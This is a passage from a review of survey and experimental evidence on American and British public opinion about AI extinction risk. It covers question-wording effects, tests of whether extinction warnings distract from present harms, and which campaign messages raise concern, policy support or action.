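The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) made a more basic criticism of YouGov's question. People asked how concerned they are might answer with how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. In April 2023 the organisation surveyed 2,444 US adults online, adjusted the results to match the population, and asked about likelihood and worry separately. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects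 of AI, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. It also estimated that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

YouGov's second poll, which set no deadline for AI, found that 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction. Part of the difference from Rethink Priorities' 22% may come from the answer scales, since "somewhat likely" is a weaker claim than "moderately likely". The deadline probably matters more. About half of YouGov's respondents thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, and without a deadline they could count extinction by AI at any point in that period.

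People might also hide views they find embarrassing. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents what percentage of other Americans they thought would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said so themselves. Some people may have been reluctant to admit the belief, but respondents may just as easily have overestimated how common it was.

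In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo. Most of them said that AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, according to Android Central (2025), yet 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. More than a tenth of respondents must have held both views. The two are compatible under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which AI can cause a catastrophe without surpassing human intelligence. A simpler explanation is that people judged each statement separately and found both plausible enough to call likely.

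The verb in a survey question matters too. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports on a May 2023 Ipsos poll in which 61% believed that AI *could* threaten civilisation. Respondents could agree with this if they thought the threat was merely possible, and they could believe civilisation was in danger without expecting extinction. Quinnipiac University used the phrase "could potentially threaten human survival" in September 2026 and found 73% concerned. Because the questions differ, the gap between these figures and YouGov's 46% or 45% may not reflect a real disagreement or a surge in concern.

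Many people are concerned about AI without being scared of it. In YouGov's 2026 poll, people chose words from a list to describe their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and only 23% "scared". In Britain, King's College London (2026) found that 41% of 2,000 people aged 16 and over agreed that they were afraid of AI, and only 24% thought it positive for humanity. The British may be more frightened than the Americans, but the question format could account for much of the gap, because agreeing with a statement is easier than picking a word from a list.

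### Lists, middle options and descriptions

The lowest figures for AI come from questions that ask people to choose among several threats. Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, and an estimated 4% of adults would choose AI, the fewest for any of the five specific threats, compared with 42% for nuclear war. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 people choose up to three causes from a longer list, and 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. Two months earlier, 43% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

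These results don't contradict each other. A person who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction and nuclear war a 15% chance would be right to choose nuclear war, and would still have good reason to be concerned about AI. A ranking shows which danger people put first, but not how large they think each one is. The rise from 4% to 16% isn't a trend, because people who can choose three threats are more likely to include AI than people who can choose only one.

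Lists can also distort comparisons between groups. In the August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Republicans took it more seriously. Far more Democrats than Republicans (56% against 12%) used one of their three choices on climate change, which left them fewer for other threats. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that liberals were the more concerned group on the direct question by September 2026.

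Whether a question offers a middle answer also changes the results, as Roser's comparison of five surveys shows. All five used random samples and asked for general views of AI, not about extinction. In June 2026 Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. Quinnipiac had asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm, 34% said good, and 11% gave some other answer or none. Concern outnumbered excitement by more than five to one in Pew's survey, while harm led good by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. The middle option may not explain the whole gap, because being excited about AI differs from expecting it to do good. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so it is much more certain that Americans lean negative on AI than how strongly they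 do.

Even the way a question describes AI may affect the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities suspected that this had made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities had also offered more answer options, which may have drawn people away from the middle. In its survey, 19% expected equal good and harm, compared with 46% in Monmouth's.

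Adding arguments to a question made less difference. YouGov's second poll in April 2023 randomly assigned people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. With no arguments, 57% supported a pause. Support was 61% when the question mentioned the pause letter and its signatories' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. Only about 330 people saw each version, so the test could have missed a modest effect. A week earlier, 69% had supported a pause when asked the version with the letter alone. The 8-point drop was larger than any difference between the three wordings. Between the two polls, other questions in the survey had changed, and the letter was no longer fresh news.

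### Belief without priority

Voters can think that AI will probably end humanity and still care more about other issues, such as food prices. The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026), the magazine's director of political data, reported that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

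Voters in the poll who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as a top issue. Of all voters, 27% expected extinction, and 25% expected it but didn't name AI. That leaves about 2% of voters, or roughly 60 people, who both expected extinction and named AI, which is about 7% of those who expected extinction. Another 4% of voters named AI without expecting extinction, which is between 5% and 6% of the voters who didn't expect it. About two-thirds of the voters who named AI therefore didn't think extinction likely, so jobs, electricity bills or something else presumably mattered more to them.

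Because of rounding, the share of voters who both expected extinction and named AI could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. People who expected extinction could therefore be less likely than others to name AI, or up to about three times as likely. Even at 3%, almost nine in ten of them did not name AI.

The claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because a question about the top two issues doesn't show who would put AI third. A person who expects extinction in fifty years may still want the government to deal with rents first. Some may think nothing can be done, and Witte's model predicts that such people would avoid the subject. Others may have called extinction likely without giving it much thought, as the Yahoo poll suggests people do.

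Jain and his colleagues argue that the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which they describe as the two most exposed to AI. Jain also compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. This is a plausible account of how concern about jobs could become politically important. It works less well for extinction, because voters would have to change their minds before it happened, in response to a smaller disaster or a warning alone.

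People are also much more concerned about nearer dangers. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, but 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 54% about privacy and 45% about jobs. Even for the reinforcement of social biases, which came last of the fifteen harms on YouGov's list, the figure was 37%. These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the distraction hypothesis, that fear of extinction has displaced concern about present harms. Between YouGov's March 2025 poll and the 2026 one, concern about extinction rose by eight points, strong concern about deepfakes rose by five, and the figures for privacy and jobs barely changed. There is no visible trade-off, though concern about present harms might have risen more without the warnings about extinction.

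### Perceived risk and support for regulation

People who see AI as dangerous are more likely to want governments to restrict it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) measured this link in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. Their score for perceived risk combined responses to four statements, one that AI is likely to cause human extinction and three about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations.

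People whose risk score was one standard deviation higher tended to score 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI development and 0.59 higher on support for bans, such as a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. These associations are strong for opinion research, and they remained after Bullock and colleagues controlled for age, income, politics and trust in governments, companies and AI itself. But the risk score combines fear of extinction with the expectation of more ordinary harm, so it can't be used to separate the two. Respondents agreed least with the statement about extinction, which averaged 3.86 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.07 for harm to future generations.

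In Rethink Priorities' survey, people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely were also more supportive of a pause on AI research. They also tended to be more supportive of a federal regulator like the one that approves medicines, but that link was not robust. Daily worry was less closely related to a belief in extinction than to a general expectation that AI would do more harm than good.

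Outside the United States, too, people who see AI as a greater risk are more supportive of regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found this in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Average support for regulating AI was above the midpoint of the scale in every country. It was highest in China, the UK and the US and lowest in South Africa and India.

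Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people see pairs of invented proposals with randomly varied features and say which they prefer. Proposals to protect people's safety beat proposals to promote innovation by 12 percentage points. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US and weaker in India, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. It was also stronger among people who saw AI as risky. However, Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to human society, so people worried about surveillance and people worried about extinction could have given the same answer.

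Because this experiment randomly assigned the goals of the proposals, it shows that a proposal's goal affects how much people like it. It doesn't show that perceived risk makes people want safety, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not randomly vary how risky people thought AI was. The AIMS survey has the same limitation. People who distrust new technology might both rate AI as risky and want strict rules. Wanting to restrain AI companies could also lead people to describe those companies' products as dangerous.

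In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who wanted AI to be "much more regulated" rose from 34% in December 2024 to 41% in March 2025, while concern about extinction barely changed, from 36% to 37%. Both rose over the following year, and support for much more regulation reached 48%. Something other than fear of extinction must have caused at least the first rise in support for regulation.

Even if perceived risk increases support for regulation, that perception may not have come from a frame. To test whether it did, researchers would need to know which messages people had seen and what they would have believed without them. The AIMS survey came closest by asking how often people encountered AI and stories about it. People who reported more exposure saw slightly less risk (a correlation of −0.11). YouGov had found the opposite for use of AI tools in April 2023, when 63% of frequent users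 were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Neither survey isolates the effect of warnings, because people choose how much they use AI or hear about it, and the AIMS measure also combines the two.

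## Experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test so far of whether fear of extinction reduces concern about present harms. Its three experiments, with 10,800 people, isolated the effect of extinction warnings by randomly selecting who saw them.

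### The headlines and the questions

The participants came from Prolific, an online service that recruits people for research. The first study had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender but did not draw them at random from either country's population.

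In each study, one group read five headlines with their opening lines about AI as an existential threat, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent.

People then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The first study asked about capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that people's answers mixed up a problem's probability with its severity, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

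Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they also reported P values adjusted for the number of tests. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
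| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
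| Present harms: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The warnings raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, but only one of those increases remained significant after the adjustment.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study. As the distraction hypothesis predicts, people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they happened. The larger third study found no such fall, but it included only Americans. Half the people in the second study were British, so a real effect on British readers remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi's statement that they found no consistent evidence of distraction describes the results better than their title does.

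In the third study, every group rated present harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, including people who had just read five headlines about extinction. The ratings for impact were roughly equal. The University of Zurich led its press release with the higher ratings for present harms, but those ratings don't test the distraction hypothesis. Concern about bias could fall and still exceed concern about extinction, so only the comparison between groups shows whether the headlines reduced it.

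The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that the results show extinction warnings clearly increase concern about present harms. The first study supports this, but the third found a smaller increase that could be due to chance. The evidence that the two concerns reinforce each other is therefore suggestive at best.

### How small an effect the experiments could detect

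The third study's estimates and P values imply standard errors of 0.13 to 0.15 points for its ten-point ratings of present harms. An experiment with standard errors of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 0.4 points, but only about a 30% chance of detecting one of 0.2. On the five-point scale, the study could reliably detect a change of about 0.15 points. These figures ignore the adjustment for multiple tests, which makes small effects even harder to detect.

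The experiments are good evidence against a large trade-off between concern about extinction and concern about present harms, but weak evidence against a partial one. For all three ten-point ratings, the 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 0.2 points, or roughly 2% of the scale. But the headlines raised the equivalent rating for existential risk by only 0.31 points. If people had lost half a point of concern about present harms for every point they gained about extinction, the fall would have been about 0.15 points, which the study would usually have missed.

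### What five headlines leave out

By February 2024, extinction warnings had been in the news for almost a year, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen many. If the first wave of warnings in 2023 had changed people's concerns, it would have changed the control group's too, and comparing the groups would not reveal that change. The experiments also do not show the effect of reading such headlines every week for years.

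The ratings also measure people's beliefs about AI rather than their priorities. A person can still think that biased hiring software is likely and harmful while deciding that preventing extinction deserves their vote or donation. Hoes and Gilardi measured some outcomes closer to priorities, including support for a petition on responsible AI, but their published test of distraction uses only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

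The evidence so far goes against the idea that extinction warnings make individuals less concerned about present harms. Similarly, in the studies of COVID-19 and climate change, a new threat barely reduced worry about an old one. Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology and has little sympathy with extinction warnings, has said that he was wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year before the experiments came out.

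But many of the critics were worried about editors, legislators and funders, and no randomized experiment has tested how the warnings affect these groups. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Gilardi would presumably agree, since he and several colleagues argued in 2024 that narratives about AI can influence research priorities and policy agendas, as Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes understanding the impact of narratives about generative AI* reports.

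### Public attention and news coverage

An early attempt to check the wider claims appeared in late 2023 on an online forum popular with people who worry about existential risk. Its author worked in AI governance and admitted being closer to the existential-risk camp than to its critics. After looking at policy, web searches, social media followers and grants, and comparing the case with environmentalism, the author concluded that the warnings had probably not drawn attention or money away from present harms so far.

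In weeks when people searched more for existential risk, they didn't generally search less for critics of the AI industry or the harms those critics describe. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The calculation controls for general interest in AI, but it assumes that nothing else affects both kinds of search, which the author conceded was false. A court case about AI and copyright, for example, could raise one and not the other. The critics Meredith Whittaker, Narayanan and Emily Bender also gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the warnings, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to dispute them.

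Later research on newspapers is mostly consistent with this. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7% mentioned existential risks. Half mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, 14% mentioned privacy and 13% bias. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on a present harm, present harms would still have dominated the coverage. But these totals cover nearly three years, so they could hide a few weeks in 2023 when extinction filled the front pages, which may have been when politicians were paying attention.

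Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, did follow the change over time, in opinion pieces from leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Of 74 pieces about AI, 31 argued mainly about short-term risks and 11 about long-term or existential ones. Both kinds became more common after the release of ChatGPT, but the short-term pieces increased more. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 and never made long-term risk their main argument. The sample is tiny, and a single mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces. Still, nobody could accuse the whole team of wanting this result. One of its members had co-written an article in February 2023 whose title translates roughly as "AI scares hide the real problems". (A colleague classified that one.)

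There is some evidence for a subtler kind of displacement, in which vague references to AI's dangers replace specific ones. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage became more alarmed after ChatGPT, and that journalists more often referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what they were. Readers of such articles learn that AI is dangerous without learning about specific harms, such as an algorithm wrongly refusing them a loan. However, vague references could increase without specific ones becoming rarer, and ChatGPT itself could have caused the change even without extinction warnings.

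There is little sign that extinction warnings pushed present harms out of the news. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from experiments on individuals, because nobody knows what newspapers would have printed without the pause letter and the statement.

### Research and grants

The strongest case for displacement comes from trends in academic publishing. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Between 2020 and 2025, papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, with the steepest rise after 2023. Papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5% and 7%. In 2025 safety overtook ethics for the first time, and ethics papers fell to 4.2% of the total at the mainstream machine-learning and language conferences.

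The ten conferences accepted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025. Ethics lost ground only in relative terms, because the conferences grew so much. Silva and Oduro argue that safety has come to overshadow ethics, but they also find that ethics research did not retreat into specialist venues. It grew slowly while safety research grew quickly.

Extinction warnings also probably did not cause most of the growth in safety research. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave as intended. Companies selling chatbots need much of this work whether or not they fear extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling AI systems.

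Silva and Oduro's more worrying finding is that only 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none of the safety papers named Black communities. Some of this gap is inevitable because their method classifies most work on social bias as ethics by definition. But they also looked at how abstracts described racial harm, regardless of category, and only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race described it as a safety problem. A university that hires a safety researcher instead of an ethics researcher will therefore probably get less work on who is being harmed now, though it is unknown how often universities make that choice.

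There is much less evidence on grants. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, complained that putting hypothetical existential harms first diverts resources and legislators' attention. But the Ford Foundation's support for her own organisation grew from a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 to a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. The same foundation gave Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

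The figures from the 2023 forum analysis make a sudden collapse in funding implausible. But they are weak evidence about the years since, and they cover only two foundations. Foundations also often take months to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 money may reflect decisions made before the warnings. The claim that extinction warnings took money from work on present harms is unsupported, but nobody has tested it well enough to call it false. A proper test would follow funders' whole budgets over several years and compare those that adopted existential risk as a cause with those that did not.

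### Political agendas

Critics have a stronger example in the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Chatham House's *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) pointed out that the programme did not specifically mention gender, although recruitment software had already led to fewer women being recommended for jobs. According to Computer Weekly, a panel at a Royal Society event shortly before the summit complained that the emphasis on existential risk was taking attention from existing harms. The government had also given £100 million to a taskforce focused particularly on public safety and global security.

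The organisers replied that other international and national bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. This division of work is reasonable if those bodies do their part. But time at the summit was limited and existential risk took up most of it, so this is about as clear a case of displaced attention as one could expect to find.

British policy moved further away from present harms in 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that a whole range of harms might go unaddressed. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025)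 attributes the change to Britain aligning itself with the new priorities of the United States, which renamed its own institute that June. Both governments were moving away from the language of safety altogether. National security and the race with China explain the shift better than fear of extinction does.

American lawmakers have discussed both present harms and existential risk. In April 2026, members of a House subcommittee raised federal workers' use of chatbots and AI-generated pornography of real people in the same meeting as fears of destruction, according to the Office of Representative Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Narayanan thinks that AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 order, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is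 a fatal error, some say* (June 2024) reported a complaint that Washington was giving existential risk too little attention, the opposite of the concern that extinction warnings distract from present harms.

Some critics would reply that counting topics is not enough. *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, by Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, urges people who care about present harms to resist the "AI safety" label even though it seems to include them. Chen fears a bureaucracy of audits and technical tests that leaves companies free to go on taking people's data. On this view, bias can stay on the agenda while the remedy shrinks from limiting what companies may do to measuring their products, a change that none of the experiments, searches or article counts would detect.

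The leading AI companies' safety policies, which state what a company will do if a model becomes too dangerous, are better evidence for this version of the argument. Silva and Oduro note that these policies mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set no level of racial discrimination at which a company must act. That doesn't prove displacement, since companies might have made no commitments on discrimination even if nobody had warned of extinction. But such a commitment is possible, because the chipmaker NVIDIA's policy requires an independent ethics committee to review cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale".

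## Experiments on which messages raise concern and support for regulation

Even if extinction warnings do little damage to other causes, campaigners still have to decide whether they are the best message for the public. Researchers and campaign groups have tested many messages about AI, and their results appear to conflict. In one experiment, the most frightening of three articles about an AI catastrophe raised perceived risk the most. In another test, fewer people said that extinction would make them act than said so about any other theme.

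Much of the conflict between studies arises because they measure different outcomes. Concern is how dangerous or worrying people find AI, policy support is whether they favour a rule, and action is something they do, such as signing a petition. A message can raise one of these without changing the others.

### Concern

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear version covered only the danger, the hope version stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. The control group read no article.

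The fear article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a seven-point scale, 9% of fear article readers chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The share of fear article readers who chose the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which seems to have limited its effect.

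Roniger wrote all three articles and acknowledged that they probably differed in more than emotional tone. To isolate the emotion, Roniger asked readers what they had felt, and those who felt more fear also saw more risk. But fear itself can't be randomly assigned, and people who already thought AI was dangerous may have been more easily frightened by the article.

Texts about ordinary harms can raise concern too. Researchers funded by Georgia State University ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024 and later published it in *Science Communication*. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health, work, public safety and education. Another read an article of the same length on AI's risks in those areas, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. A control group read only a definition of AI.

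On a seven-point scale, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 points, twice as much as the benefits article raised them (0.40). The risk article also reduced support for developing AI further by 0.67 points, while the benefits article increased it by 0.24. The paper gives the same two figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a misprint. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not remove equally impatient people from the control group, so the groups were no longer perfectly comparable and the true effects may be somewhat smaller.

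These effects are large for a single text, perhaps partly because the article was long. An earlier American experiment used pictures and a one-sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who saw the warning and 58% among those who saw no message. But the longer article also listed several dangers that readers could imagine, so we can't tell whether its length or its content made the difference.

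There is some direct evidence that vivid messages raise more concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories that gave statistics. Extinction is hard to present this way because everyone would be a victim.

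Some campaigners want to reduce fear of extinction. The FrameWorks Institute is an American non-profit that advises charities and campaigners on communication. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises people who campaign on bias to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it has no human awareness. The institute says this definition pushes existential fears into the background and helps people see AI as something humans control.

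The evidence that the definition calms people comes from interviews and focus groups, where participants who had expected AI to take over seemed reassured. The FrameWorks Institute also surveyed 7,867 American adults, but it did not ask them about extinction. The charts it published to support its advice show that beliefs about bias and about whether AI needs humans changed by about 2% to 7%, compared with people who read nothing. The surveys ended in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, so the advice is older than its date suggests.

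The definition also assumes an answer to the question in dispute. People who warn of extinction generally claim that a capable system could be dangerous whether or not it is conscious. A reader who stops worrying because AI lacks consciousness therefore hasn't been given a reason to reject the warning.

### Support for regulation

All three of Roniger's articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the study would usually have missed a difference smaller than about 0.23 standard deviations. The study shows that warning people about catastrophe increases support for a regulator, but it doesn't show that hope works better than fear.

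Readers of the hope article were more likely to think that regulation would be effective, and people who thought so were more supportive of it. This fits the prediction, from Witte's model of fear appeals, that a warning works better when it comes with a credible remedy. However, the mixed article did not do best, as the model suggests it should have, since it combined a strong threat with a remedy.

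Fear had its clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fear article raised support the most, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to want a pause. One explanation is that people want a regulator if they think the danger is manageable and a pause if they don't. Roniger warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so this pattern should be tested again before anyone bases a campaign on it.

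In the *Science Communication* experiment, the risk article raised people's ratings of the importance of federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, less than a third of its effect on support for developing AI. The benefits article did not reduce support for regulation, so people can evidently become more enthusiastic about AI and still want the government to regulate it.

The largest experiment on policy support is about jobs and does not mention extinction. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, with funding from the Italian province of Bolzano. Some read one of three statements on automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs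 and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, he or she predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The third statement combined the two.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements mostly affected people who started with the opposite view. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic about AI and work.

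Support for particular policies depended less on which statement people read. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistributive measures such as a higher minimum wage and a universal income. Mentioning the subject may have been enough to produce this effect. The pessimistic and optimistic statements did differ in their effect on support for a tax on robots, the policy most directly related to their content.

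A message may not need to mention catastrophe to win support for rules meant to prevent one. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the American research firm held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about what they are hearing. They supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks:

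- government testing of AI systems for risks
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stricter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more local say over data centres

This result is useful to campaigners but weak as evidence about the wider public, because Engagious gives no numbers for the groups or the scores and did not randomly assign anyone to different messages. It also seems to conflict with the survey by Bullock and colleagues, in which people who saw more risk were much more supportive of bans and of slowing AI down, though the policies were different. Someone can want companies to report accidents without fearing extinction, but a ban on AI smarter than humans makes little sense to anyone who thinks such AI would be harmless.

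Ceiling effects could also explain why worry made no difference. If nearly everyone supports a measure, worried people cannot support it much more than others do, and no message can raise support by much. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, cites a poll in which 89% of Britons wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. A message could raise that figure by at most 11 points, so finding no effect on such a question does not show that the message is weak. Researchers could learn more by asking about measures that divide people, or by asking what people would give up to get a measure passed.

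### Action

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages they thought would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least motivating of four messages each time. The work came from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the communications agency Blue State, and the paper argues for mobilising the public through everyday concerns.

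On average, the jobs theme performed best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but the results are less uniform. Existential risk was worst or second-worst in most groups, and it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Americans aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality.

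This method gives clear rankings because people can't call every message compelling. But without a control group, it can't show whether all 18 messages move people to act or none does. Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, while the other two were chosen as best about as often as worst. A better-written extinction message might also have done better.

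A British trial of 3,467 adults had similar results. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran it in March 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index of willingness to act, the message about environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that these are relative scores, not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of the participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation, but the essay doesn't break down the signatures by message, so they don't show whether people who read about extinction were less likely to sign.

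Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. Roniger had found that both fear and hope went with stronger intentions to read about AI risk and discuss it, but those activities differ from protesting. Anger usually needs a target, and the Center for AI Safety's sentence doesn't provide one, whereas a data centre has an owner and a planning application that people can oppose. Another British message test, *UK Compass*, found that a promise to rein in the power of technology billionaires was the only frame that appealed to both Green voters and supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK. That frame also gave people somebody to oppose, though the test measured support rather than action.

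Stated willingness is a poor guide to behaviour. After reading the politician's statement, participants in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues could choose one of three petitions to support, or none. About 43% said they would sign one. At the end of the survey they received a link to their chosen petition on Change.org, but only about 3% of the sample signed, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. Some of the drop-off must come from the inconvenience of leaving the survey, but campaigners face much the same problem with their petitions.

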